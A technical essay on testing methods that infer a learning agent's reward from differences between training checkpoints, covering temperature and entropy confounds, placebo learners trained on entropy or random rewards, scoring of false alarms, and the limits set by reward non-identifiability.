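The tester records one checkpoint at a temperature of 1 and labels the recordings "early", then records the same checkpoint at a temperature of 1/3 and labels those "late". Any reward inferred from the difference between the two sets is false, and resampling both at the same temperature should remove it. If it doesn't, the setup has a fault, such as a leftover exploration schedule.

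A harder version of the test makes the change in the weights. The last layer of most softmax policies is linear, so multiplying its weights and biases by 3 turns the early checkpoint into learner S. Resampling at a shared temperature then fails to remove the difference between the checkpoints, while entropy matching and greedy choice should both remove it.

The tester should judge the inferred reward itself, not the performance of a policy trained on it, for the reasons D-REX illustrated. The false alarm is easier to see when the frozen policy has a pointless habit.

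### A model trained only to be more certain

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* provides a ready-made placebo. Its training loss is the average entropy of the model's token choices, so the loss falls whenever the model becomes more certain. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, for 10 steps on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail, without using the answer in the loss.

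| Benchmark | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 53.0 | 78.8 |
| Minerva | 11.0 | 35.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 17.2 | 39.7 |
| AMC23 | 44.1 | 70.3 |
| KK (logic puzzles) | 1.0 | 17.4 |
| MBPP | 48.9 | 65.1 |

Gains averaged 24.7 points on the four mathematics benchmarks (the first four rows). These are peak results, and the researchers chose a training temperature at which results varied widely because that made a high peak more likely. Gains also depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B's average over all six benchmarks rose only from 32.0% to 33.1%, and its MATH-500 score fell from 49.0% to 42.6%. A model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning fell from 49.3% to 44.5%.

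An observer who compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training would see many more correct answers and might infer a reward for correctness, which the loss did not contain. Entropy matching may not remove all of this false reward. The researchers found that training made the distribution of logits more skewed to the right. Uniform sharpening multiplies every logit by the same constant, which leaves skewness unchanged, so training probably did more than that. But the evidence is weak because each model's logits came from its own responses.

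Information about correctness also enters the placebo through the choice of training problem. The researchers picked one that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which they could only know by checking its answers. A stricter test would pick the problem at random and fix the number of steps in advance. The number of steps matters because average accuracy peaked at around step 10 and then declined, although the entropy loss kept falling. The training signal never changed, so a method fails the test if it infers that the model pursued correct answers up to step 10 and avoided them afterwards.

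#### The response to temperature

Models trained for certainty became less accurate as the sampling temperature rose, while reinforcement-trained models often became more accurate. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning moves useful tokens from the bottom of the ranking to the middle, where the model needs a higher temperature to sample them. Training for certainty instead favours tokens that were already near the top.

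The contrast is useful because heating a model that training has only sharpened just brings back the original. If training multiplied the logits by $c$, the late model's accuracy at temperature $T$ is

$$\text{Acc}_{late}(T) = \text{Acc}_{early}(T/c)$$

so its accuracy curve is the early curve stretched by a factor of $c$. A late model that becomes more accurate when heated, and exceeds anything the early one achieves at any temperature, must have changed in some other way.

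Testers can't tell whether a learner has new preferences just from whether its accuracy rises or falls. Suppose A is the correct answer for learner S and B is the correct answer for learner P. At the late checkpoint, both learners are right 79% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 51% at a temperature of 3, although only P has new preferences. The early checkpoint matches S's 79% when cooled to a temperature of one third, but it never chooses B more than half the time at any temperature. Testers should run the early checkpoint over the same range of temperatures as the late one, plot accuracy against temperature for both, and check whether stretching the early curve along the temperature axis reproduces the late curve.

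### A model trained only to be less certain

Training a model to raise its token entropy can also improve accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) mainly studied training with a reward for correct answers to a single problem. They also removed the reward and kept only a term that raises token entropy. This increased Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 27.4 points, from 36.0%. They report similar improvements for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

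Tianle Wang reran the experiment with the original code and reported the results in a blog post. Accuracy rose from 39.8% to a peak of 63.8% at step 60. He first suspected the evaluation temperature was responsible, but at different stages of training the model did better at temperature 0 than at 0.6. The gain at temperature 0 means training changed some of the model's top choices.

The cause is not settled. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* notes that Wang, Yang and colleagues left a rigorous analysis to future work. Answer format is one possible cause. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that much of the improvement from their reward-based training, even with the full data set, came from correcting the format of the model's answers. A base model that often formats its answers badly could improve under many kinds of training, including training that only disrupts its usual behavior.

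This learner is useful to test alongside the certainty-trained one because the two studies used the same sail problem but pushed entropy in opposite directions. If a method infers a reward for correct answers from both learners, it may be responding to something they share, such as better formatting. Using both also tests whether entropy matching works in both directions, since the tester has to cool the late checkpoint here instead of heating it.

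### Learners given random rewards

Random rewards give a learner no information about what it should do. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way, giving each response a reward of 1 with 50% probability and 0 otherwise, regardless of content. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

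Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, from a starting score of 49.4%. Rewards for correct answers added 29.1 points, rewards for matching selected wrong answers added 24.1, and rewards for putting any answer in a box added 13.8. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the random and wrong-answer rewards. On the 2025 AIME problems, which are newer than the models' training data, every reward except the one for correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

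#### A habit that looks like a goal

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained Python code, although the model couldn't run it. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to as much as 95.6%. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, so writing code seems to account for part of the accuracy gain under random rewards.

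An observer using the log-ratio formula would give code an apparent reward 2.46 higher than no code and conclude that the learner is rewarded for writing Python. But the learner was already more likely to write code than not. If each response were a single choice between code and no code, dividing the temperature by 5 would produce the same shift, and entropy matching would remove the false reward. The model generates text token by token, however, so the tester has to check whether matching token entropy also removes it.

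#### Explanations for the gains

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 80% can rise to 96%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, which favours what the model already does. In their original experiments, runs with clipping improved and wrote more code. Runs without clipping did not reproduce this within 650 steps, but other unclipped runs rose or fell by chance.

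Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without it. Entropy, however, fell with clipping and rose without it. A learner trained on random rewards can therefore become either more or less random, so testers should include both kinds.

They also found gains in QwQ-32B and a version of Llama trained on another model's reasoning. They argue that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If $n$ of $G$ sampled responses are correct, they calculate the expected damage as $n(G-n)/G$. With 16 responses, this is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct, but also 1.75 when only 2 are correct. The damage always equals the total push towards correct responses that accurate rewards would have given, so the average push under random rewards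 is zero for both weak and strong models. The formula may help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which neither model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave Qwen steady gains. The paper also reports that the apparent gains on MATH-500 largely brought the model up to the score it already had with greedy decoding and no chat template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also list *Spurious Rewards* among papers whose baseline scores they dispute.

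*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorisation inside the model and describes layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. However, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, so questions the model truly learned to answer would also count as leaked.

Memorised problems can't explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained publicly released checkpoints of OLMo-2 on synthetic arithmetic. At one checkpoint, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs produced most of the gain, finishing between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect was erratic, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to 26.8 points across twelve checkpoints from the same phase of training.

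The prompt seems to matter too. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They acknowledge that the model may simply learn a better way to choose its outputs, which would be close to sharpening.

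*Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the question open, because the studies use different prompts, clipping and models. A tester doesn't have to settle it to use these learners as placebos. Mao and colleagues prove that independent random rewards carry no information about which responses are correct. If $R_t$ is the reward, $C_t$ the correctness of the response, $H_t$ the training history and $X_t$ the prompt, then the mutual information is

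$$I(R_t; C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0$$

If nobody uses accuracy to decide when to stop training or which runs to keep, changing the definition of a correct answer would leave the training process unchanged. A method that reports correctness as the trained goal is therefore wrong, even if accuracy rose during training.

A sound method may still find a real preference change in a single run, because random updates can shift a model's preferences. Such changes should differ from run to run. If the same change keeps appearing, as the preference for code might, the method has probably found an old habit that training strengthens.

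### A learner given a known reward

A method that always returns zero would pass every placebo test, so the tester also needs to try the method on a learner with a real goal. The most informative case is a reward that goes against the learner's early preferences, such as rewarding B in the three-action example when the early checkpoint prefers A. A sound method should then rank B first, whereas sharpening alone would favour A.

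Shao and colleagues trained models that could be used to test the controls. One reward was 1 whenever a response contained the word "python", and within 20 steps over 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained code. Because the model already favoured code, this case is easy for a method with no control for randomness and hard for entropy matching. Another reward required a correct answer without the word "python", so a sound method should infer that this learner was rewarded for correct answers and penalised for using the word.

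Another useful test compares two learners that differ only in their reward. Mao and colleagues trained OLMo-2 from a late pre-training checkpoint with an accuracy of 2.5%. Correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. A method should infer a reward for correctness from the progress of the learner trained with correct rewards, but not from that of the other learner. A pair trained from the later checkpoint is a harder test, because half the random-reward runs there also improved greatly.

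### Real checkpoints in shuffled order

The tester keeps the real checkpoints, assigns them random ages and repeats the inference many times. The rewards inferred from these shuffled orders show how large a reward can arise by chance. If the reward inferred from the true order isn't unusually large compared with these, the original result is not evidence of progress towards anything.

The tester should shuffle whole checkpoints, not single trajectories, because trajectories from one checkpoint resemble each other. This resemblance also lets a flexible network learn to recognise each checkpoint and rank new trajectories from it in whatever order it was taught, which can make a shuffled result look accurate. Accuracy is therefore informative only on checkpoints the network has never seen.

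This test needs at least five checkpoints to reach the usual 5% threshold if the tester looks only at the size of the inferred reward. Reversing the order of the checkpoints changes only the reward's sign, so the true order always ties with its reverse. Four checkpoints have 24 possible orders, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/24, or 8.3%. With five checkpoints it is 2/120, or 1.7%.

Shuffling the checkpoints can't show that a control for randomness works, because it scrambles the fall in temperature along with everything else. The true order would stand out from the shuffled ones even for a frozen policy whose temperature fell steadily. The test can, however, detect a reward model that finds a pattern in any ranking.

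### Scoring the tests

#### False alarms

For the placebo learners, the main score is the false-positive rate, the share of training runs in which the method reports a goal. An inferred reward is never exactly zero, so the tester has to decide beforehand how large it must be to count as a goal. The tester can set this threshold on one group of placebo runs and measure the false-positive rate on another.

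If none of 8 independent runs gives a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. With 16 such runs the limit is 17%, and getting it below 5% takes 59. The tester should also report the rate separately for each kind of placebo, because a method that handles falling temperature perfectly may fail on every random-reward learner.

#### Distance from the true reward

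For the learner with a known reward, the score should ignore differences that don't affect behaviour. In a one-step task, a simple choice is the Pearson distance

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the inferred and true rewards. It is 0 if they match up to a constant and a positive scale, and 1 if they are exact opposites. In longer tasks, the tester first has to remove differences due to potential shaping. The measure doesn't work for placebos whose true reward is the same everywhere, because the correlation is then undefined.

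Like learner S, learner P could have come about in two ways, and the right method depends on which one is true.

| History of learner P | True reward or score change for A, B, C | Distance without matching | Distance with late checkpoint heated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward at constant temperature | 0.5, 2.5, 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| A and B swap scores and temperature falls | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

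Both methods rank B first in both cases, so a test that checked only the top action would miss the difference.

#### Why one training run is not enough

Training runs with identical settings can end very differently. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* found that average accuracy varied by up to a factor of two across random seeds, and based its conclusions on at least 16 runs. With an OLMo-2 checkpoint, four of eight random-reward runs improved greatly, so a tester who trained only one learner would have had about an even chance of seeing the effect.

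An average can hide this too. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained 16 copies of a model on fixed responses from an earlier checkpoint, with random rewards. The average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. Testers should therefore report the result of every run.

Drawing more samples from one checkpoint reduces the effect of chance in sampling but not in training. Policies with equal scores can also behave differently, as Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They measure the difference by comparing the action probabilities of separately trained policies in the states those policies tend to visit. A tester can use the same measure to see how much policies vary between runs before attributing a difference between checkpoints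 to a goal.

The temperature must stay fixed for that comparison as well. Hussing and colleagues prove that if two policies' scores for each action differ by at most $\kappa$ times a shared temperature, the divergence between the policies is at most $2\kappa$. Raising the temperature therefore makes any two runs look more alike, even if their scores differ as much as before.

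## What the controls leave in place and what they remove by mistake

Each of the four controls addresses only some of the ways a late checkpoint can differ from an early one. Some differences remain under all four because they come from the learner's skill, not its randomness. Entropy matching can also remove real evidence about the reward.

### Four controls and nine confounds

The table assumes the observer follows the procedures described earlier. For the first three controls, the observer draws new runs with the training exploration schedule switched off. "Same entropy" means one temperature per checkpoint, "same action noise" means greedy choice under the same low level of outside noise, and "same time window" means the same start times within the original recordings. The marks follow from the procedures and the worked examples, and nobody has measured them.

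| Confound | Same temperature | Same entropy | Same action noise | Same time window | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler settings | Removed | Removed | Removed | Untouched | New runs replace the old settings |
| Logit growth | Untouched | Removed | Removed | Untouched | Only a separate temperature or greedy choice cancels larger logits |
| Uneven sharpening across states | Untouched | Reduced | Removed | Untouched | One temperature can't undo different factors in different rooms, but the top action survives them all |
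| External noise | Removed | Removed | Removed | Untouched | New runs leave out the old noise or apply it equally |
| Elapsed time | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Removed | Equal randomness evens out episode lengths only where randomness made them differ |
| Survival | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Made worse | Late windows contain only the runs that lasted |
| States visited because of skill | Untouched | Untouched | Made worse | Reduced | Greedy choice can turn a near-tie into a different route |
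| Competence | Untouched | Reduced | Untouched | Untouched | Heating makes the late checkpoint clumsier, but not ignorant |
| Order in which skills are learned | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | The observer sees only what changed between the two checkpoints |

A combination of controls can address most of the confounds in the first six rows. The observer matches entropy on new runs, or has both checkpoints choose greedily under equal noise, and then picks a window early enough that no run has ended. This combination doesn't remove the last three confounds, which need separate tests.

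### Skilled learners reach different states

A robot that has learned to open a stiff door will spend more time in the storeroom behind it at any temperature. This matters for T-REX because it assigns rewards to states. If the late robot is nine times as likely as the early one to be in the storeroom, the log-ratio formula gives every storeroom state a reward of ln 9, or 2.20, so the grey floor gets as much credit as the parcels.

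The observer can test for this by comparing the two checkpoints' choices in the same states. *I Don't Think So* (2021) describes a method for showing people how two agents differ. One agent acts, and in each state it reaches, the method records the action the other agent would have taken. The first agent's actions determine which states come up, so the method then swaps the roles. An observer comparing two checkpoints should also let each one act in turn.

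The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, made a one-sided version of this comparison for language models. They took responses to AIME problems from two reinforcement-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B. At every position, they compared the next-token probabilities of the trained model with those of the base model, given the same preceding text. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

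$$JS = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(\pi_{base}\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(\pi_{RL}\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi_{base}+\pi_{RL})$$

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to ln 2, or 0.69. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained with a method called DAPO, and at more than 98% for SimpleRL, a model trained with tighter constraints.

These percentages alone do not rule out uniform sharpening, because it barely changes positions where the base model is already confident. If the base model gives one token 99% and another 1%, multiplying the logits by 1.5 produces a divergence of only about 0.002. Uniform sharpening is harder to reconcile with the fact that some positions where the base model was uncertain hardly changed. DAPO also produced divergences above 0.1 at positions where the base model was confident, but sharpening can never produce more than 0.004 when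 one token already has 99%. Training therefore changed these models unevenly, and a single matched temperature can't undo that.

On average, divergence was highest near the beginning of a response, fell in the middle and rose slightly towards the end, so an observer who took a time window from the middle would miss much of the change. All of these measurements used text from the trained models, and the base model's text might give different percentages.

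Comparing single choices in shared states can miss evidence about the learner's reward, because the learner's goal may be to reach a particular state. A robot rewarded for being in the storeroom reveals this by going there, but the observer will not see it do so if both checkpoints start inside. Running each checkpoint for several steps from a range of shared states recovers some of this evidence.

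### Better skills can look like new goals

As a learner improves at reaching its goal, it also improves at the steps that lead there. The delivery robot turns more door handles as it improves, so an observer may wrongly infer that it is rewarded for turning them.

Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a way to separate differences in ability from differences in preference. It requires each agent's Q-function, which estimates the long-run value of every action, and an environment that the observer can restart from any state. When the agents choose different actions in a state $s$, the method runs each of them for $k$ steps from there, ending in states $o_A$ and $o_B$. The disagreement counts as a preference if it meets three conditions:

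- Both agents are confident. The method applies a softmax to each agent's action values, takes the largest result for each agent, and requires the average of the two to exceed a threshold $\alpha$.
- They value the starting state similarly, so that $|V_A(s)-V_B(s)| < \beta$.
- They value their own outcomes similarly, so that $|V_A(o_A)-V_B(o_B)| < \gamma$.

Here $V$ is an agent's highest action value in a state, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Gajcin and colleagues suggest an $\alpha$ of at least 0.8 and a $\beta$ and $\gamma$ of at most 0.1. They test the method on a simulated car that has to merge into a lane where another car is driving. The car earns 1,000 points for merging, loses 1,000 for crashing and loses 10 for leaving the road. A cautious policy can merge behind the other car and a fast one in front of it. If the two policies have similar expected returns, the disagreement is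 a preference. If one has a much lower $V$ in the state where it ends up, it is probably a worse driving policy.

The confidence condition can discard a real change in preference when the agents are two checkpoints of one learner. If the logits stand in for action values, the early checkpoint's largest probability is 0.51 and learner P's is 0.79. The average, 0.65, is too low, so the method would discard P's real switch from A to B. Larger logits would raise the average, so sharpening affects what counts as a preference. The condition on the starting state is also strict, since an early checkpoint may expect less from every state just because it can do less. Few disagreements will pass, but those that do are more credible. Many learners, including most language models, have no Q-function to check.

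A simpler test is to change the task so that the means is no longer needed for the end. The observer can put the parcels on the near side of the door, where the robot can reach them without turning the handle, and run both checkpoints again. If the late robot stops turning handles, it was turning them to reach the parcels. If it continues, it may have a reward for turning handles or only a habit, and the observer can't tell which from this test.

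Some theory supports varying the environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a 2022 proof that an inferred reward transfers if the observer sees behaviour in environments whose transition matrices (tables of where each action leads) are linearly independent. This holds even if the observer can't identify the reward completely.

### Skills arrive in order

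Learners usually master easy skills before hard ones, and the inferred reward is higher for whatever improved between the two checkpoints. The table shows a robot with two skills at three points in training. Each skill is modelled as a separate choice to do something or not, so the apparent reward is the change in log-odds.

| Skill | Start | Middle | End | Apparent reward, first half | Apparent reward, second half |
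|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening doors | 10% | 90% | 95% | 4.39 | 0.75 |
| Stacking parcels | 1% | 2% | 60% | 0.70 | 4.30 |

An observer of the first half of training would conclude that the robot's goal is to open doors, and an observer of the second half that it is to stack parcels, even if the goal stayed the same throughout. Over the whole of training, the two skills have nearly equal apparent rewards, 5.14 and 5.00.

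To test for this, the observer can save several checkpoints and infer a reward for each interval. An inferred reward that moves from one skill to the next suggests a learning order. The first checkpoint should come from before training if possible, because a skill mastered before that checkpoint hardly changes afterward and gets almost no inferred reward, however much the learner values it.

### When matching deletes the answer

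Entropy matching removes the whole fall in randomness, including any part that occurs because the learner has discovered that one action is much better. Learner S, for example, could be a Boltzmann learner whose $\beta$ stayed at 1 while its estimates of the rewards rose from 1, 0.5 and 0 to the true values of 3, 1.5 and 0. Raising the temperature of its late checkpoint to 3 would hide what it learned, because the action probabilities would then be the same as at the early checkpoint.

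The loss is greatest when the early checkpoint has learned almost nothing. Suppose its logits for actions A, B and C are 0.1, 0 and 0, and the late checkpoint's are 5, 0 and 0. The late checkpoint picks A 148 times as often as B. Raising its temperature to 50 matches its entropy to the early checkpoint's, but also makes the two policies identical.

Equalising the checkpoints' entropies removes evidence of how strongly the learner prefers an action. In the two models that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study, this matters little for a no-regret learner, whose behaviour doesn't generally reveal that strength. A Boltzmann learner with a known, fixed $\beta$ does reveal it, so the observer should not equalise the entropies in that case.

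#### Why entropy falls in language models

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse of entropy mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, which come from responses that scored above average. This suggests, but does not prove, that the fall in entropy contains information about the reward, because random rewards also give half the responses above-average scores. The paper also finds that models with a more severe collapse are worse calibrated, so their confidence is a poor guide to how often they are right. Comparing checkpoints without matching their randomness may therefore overstate how much better the model's most likely action is.

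The training algorithm can also change entropy by itself, for example through clipping. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the limit on lowering a token's probability pushes entropy up and the limit on raising it pushes entropy down. The Qwen Pilot Team saw a matching pattern in two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with DAPO on the same data. With an upper limit of 0.2, entropy at the positions that changed most ended up lower than with a limit of 0.28. Two learners with the same reward can therefore differ in how much their entropy falls, so the size of the fall doesn't measure preference. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that training at a higher temperature delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it.

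As a possible compromise, the observer could remove only the part of the fall in randomness that the algorithm would have caused anyway. The observer trains a placebo learner with the same settings and measures how much its logits grow. If they grow by a factor of 1.5 while the real learner's grow by 3, the observer samples the late checkpoint at temperature 1.5 instead of 3. For learner S, this leaves an apparent reward of 1, 0.5 and 0. The method is untested and assumes that the algorithm affects both learners equally. Random-reward learners also vary so much that the observer would need many placebo runs.

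#### Reporting both results

Without a good estimate of that factor, an observer should report both the unmatched reward, which is inferred by treating all of the sharpening as evidence of a goal, and the matched reward, which is inferred by treating none of it that way. A conclusion that holds across the range between them doesn't depend on why entropy fell.

Heating learner P's late checkpoint to any temperature $c$ from 1 to 3 gives A an apparent reward of $1.5/c - 1$ and B one of $3/c - 0.5$, relative to C. B leads A by 2 points without matching and by 1 point with full matching, so the observer can say with some confidence that the learner has moved towards B. But A's reward falls from 0.5 to −0.5, so whether the learner moved towards or away from A, relative to C, depends on the cause of the sharpening. For learner S, the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 without matching and all zero with full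 matching, so publishing only the matched result would present an open question as evidence that nothing changed.

### Why a change has no single split

There is no single answer to how much of a change comes from sharpening and how much from new preferences, and Learner P shows why. The table gives its probability of choosing B at each combination of preferences and randomness.

| | High randomness | Low randomness |
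|---|---|---|
| Early preferences | 0.307 | 0.175 |
| Late preferences | 0.506 | 0.786 |

P actually moved from 0.307 to 0.786, a rise of 0.478 before rounding. The observer gets the other two values by heating the late checkpoint and cooling the early one. There are two ways to get from the first value to the last:

- If the preferences change first, B rises by 0.199, and sharpening then adds 0.279.
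- If the sharpening comes first, B falls by 0.132, and the change in preferences then adds 0.610.

Sharpening amplifies whatever the learner already prefers, so it hurt B under the early preferences, which favor A, and helped B under the late ones, which favor B. If only the preferences or only the sharpness had changed, both paths would give the same split.

Demographers and economists have the same difficulty when they explain a gap between two groups. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) compares two standard methods. Evelyn Kitagawa's 1955 method divides a difference in, say, death rates into a part due to age structure and a part due to the death rates at each age. It averages over both groups instead of choosing one as the reference. A three-part version adds an interaction term. The Oaxaca–Blinder method, which economists use for wage gaps, usually takes one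 group as the reference, and the choice can affect the result.

Applying these conventions to learner P gives the following splits of the same rise.

| Convention | Preferences | Sharpening | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences first | +0.199 | +0.279 | |
| Sharpening first | +0.610 | −0.132 | |
| Average of both orders | +0.405 | +0.074 | |
| Three parts, starting from the early checkpoint | +0.199 | −0.132 | +0.411 |

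The seemingly neutral average hides the opposite effects that sharpening had on the two paths. The average also depends on the scale. In log-odds of B against A, sharpening adds 1 on one path and subtracts 1 on the other, so its average contribution is exactly zero. An observer should publish all four probabilities so that readers can see the interaction.

### Behaviour does not separate a goal from its pursuit

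Randomness is only one part of how a learner turns a goal into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the whole process a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$. To find an agent's reward from its policy, an observer has to split the policy into a planner and a reward with $p(R)=\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward is compatible with every policy, because a planner can ignore its input and always return $\pi$.

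The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always returns $\pi$.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does, and greedily takes the most rewarding action.
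- The agent gets a reward of −1 for doing what $\pi$ does, and greedily takes the least rewarding action.

Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation also produces one that is almost as simple. Learner P may like B and choose well, or dislike B and choose as badly as it can. Observing the learner in more environments doesn't show which explanation is right, since both predict the same behavior everywhere.

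Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is weaker where they claim that a sensible account of a human is more complex than the absurd ones. They support this claim only informally and state it as a conjecture. The sensible account could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour. This objection does not help rule out the reversed explanation, which is about as simple as the original.

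#### What this means for checkpoints

Progress-based inference assumes that later behaviour is better by the learner's own standard, which Armstrong and Mindermann do not assume. This excludes a reward of zero and the negative of any reward on which the learner improved. But it allows a reward for behaving like the late checkpoint, such as the log-ratio reward. The average of that reward under the late policy is $KL(\pi_L\|\pi_E)$, which is never negative, and its average under the early policy is $-KL(\pi_E\|\pi_L)$, which is never positive. For learner S, the averages are 0.19 and −0.24. Any change in the policy therefore counts as progress on some reward, so finding a reward that fits doesn't confirm that the learner has a goal.

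Matching entropy makes the early and late planners equally random but leaves their other differences in place. Suppose the early robot believes the parcels are behind the left door, and the late one has learned they are behind the middle door. Both want parcels and choose with the same entropy, but the observer infers that the robot has come to like the middle door. The observer could make the same mistake if the late robot planned ten steps ahead and the early one only two.

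#### Replies to the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals. People judge what others want all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and ask how few would be enough to infer goals.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to answer this with simulated agents that had human-like biases, such as short planning horizons and overconfidence. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. This assumption isn't enough by itself, because an agent that always minimises the reversed reward also plans consistently. They therefore also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows its reward in some of the tasks. In the second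 case, the observer first trains a neural network on the tasks with known rewards to plan as the agent does, then uses it to infer the other rewards. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network's own planning errors lowered performance by far more than this improved it.

Learning changes how an agent plans, so two checkpoints from different stages of training probably plan differently, even though a single checkpoint may well plan the same way in two similar rooms. Known goals can still help if the learner follows instructions. The observer can then give both checkpoints the same explicit tasks and measure how much better the late one does. Improvement on every task, whatever its goal, suggests greater competence.

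Other methods make assumptions about learning itself. The gradient-ascent rule in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* excludes the reversed reward, for which the same updates would be steps downhill, but the conclusion is only as good as the rule. Brown and colleagues acknowledge in the D-REX paper that observations alone can't identify a reward, and argue that rankings narrow the possibilities. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that

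$$k = \log_2\frac{1}{1-x/100}$$

random constraints are enough to reduce the ambiguity by $x$%, so seven would remove 99% of it. They note that sampling such constraints is infeasible in practice. Ranked pairs from two checkpoints are also far from random, because every pair contains the same confounds.

An observer could also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls instead of folding. She may want to win money, or she may want to charm her opponent Bob by letting him win. In one version of her algorithm, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Her action is the same in both, but the code reveals her goal, provided that variables with names like "chance of winning" mean what they appear to mean. An observer can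 often read an artificial learner's weights, which no one can do with a human, but the weights have no variable names.

### An order of work

1. State what the comparison assumes about the learner, including why later behaviour should be better by its own standard.
2. Resample both checkpoints at the same temperature, with exploration off and the same start states, and infer the unmatched reward.
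3. Match entropy by heating the late checkpoint, then by cooling the early one, and infer the reward each time. Repeat with separate matching for groups of similar states.
4. Compare greedy choices under equal, low outside noise.
5. Check how long the new runs last, and choose matched windows that nearly all runs reach.
6. Compare the checkpoints in shared states, with each one leading in turn.
7. Change the task so that suspected means no longer serve the suspected end.
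8. Repeat the analysis for several intervals of training and for independent training runs.
9. Put placebo learners through the same steps, and report every result, matched and unmatched.

An observer with little computing time can begin with step 3's entropy calculations and step 4's greedy choices, which are quick to compute because they need only stored logits. If the top actions never differ and one temperature makes the two policies identical, no difference remains to examine in the later steps.

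### A checklist for judging a comparison

| Question | Why a poor answer matters |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers draw new runs, or reuse recordings from training? | Recordings mix the policy with old temperatures and exploration noise |
| Do they give the temperature, truncation, noise and length limit for each checkpoint? | Any of these can produce a difference by itself |
| If they matched entropy, which kind did they match, and in which states? | Token and answer entropy can move in opposite directions, and an average can hide uneven sharpening |
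| Do they report unmatched results too? | Matching may have deleted a real preference |
| Does the conclusion hold whichever checkpoint they adjust? | The size of a reward, and sometimes its order, depends on that choice |
| What share of runs reached the time window? | Survivors may differ from the runs that ended |
| Did both checkpoints face the same states? | Places that only a skilled learner reaches can look like goals |
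| Could the inferred goal be a means to something else? | Means also become more common as a learner improves |
| How many checkpoints and training runs did they use? | One interval shows one stage of learning, and one run may be an accident |
| How often did the method report a goal for a placebo learner? | Without this rate, readers can't tell a discovery from a false alarm |
| Do they attribute a percentage of the change to sharpening? | The percentage depends on the order and the scale they chose |
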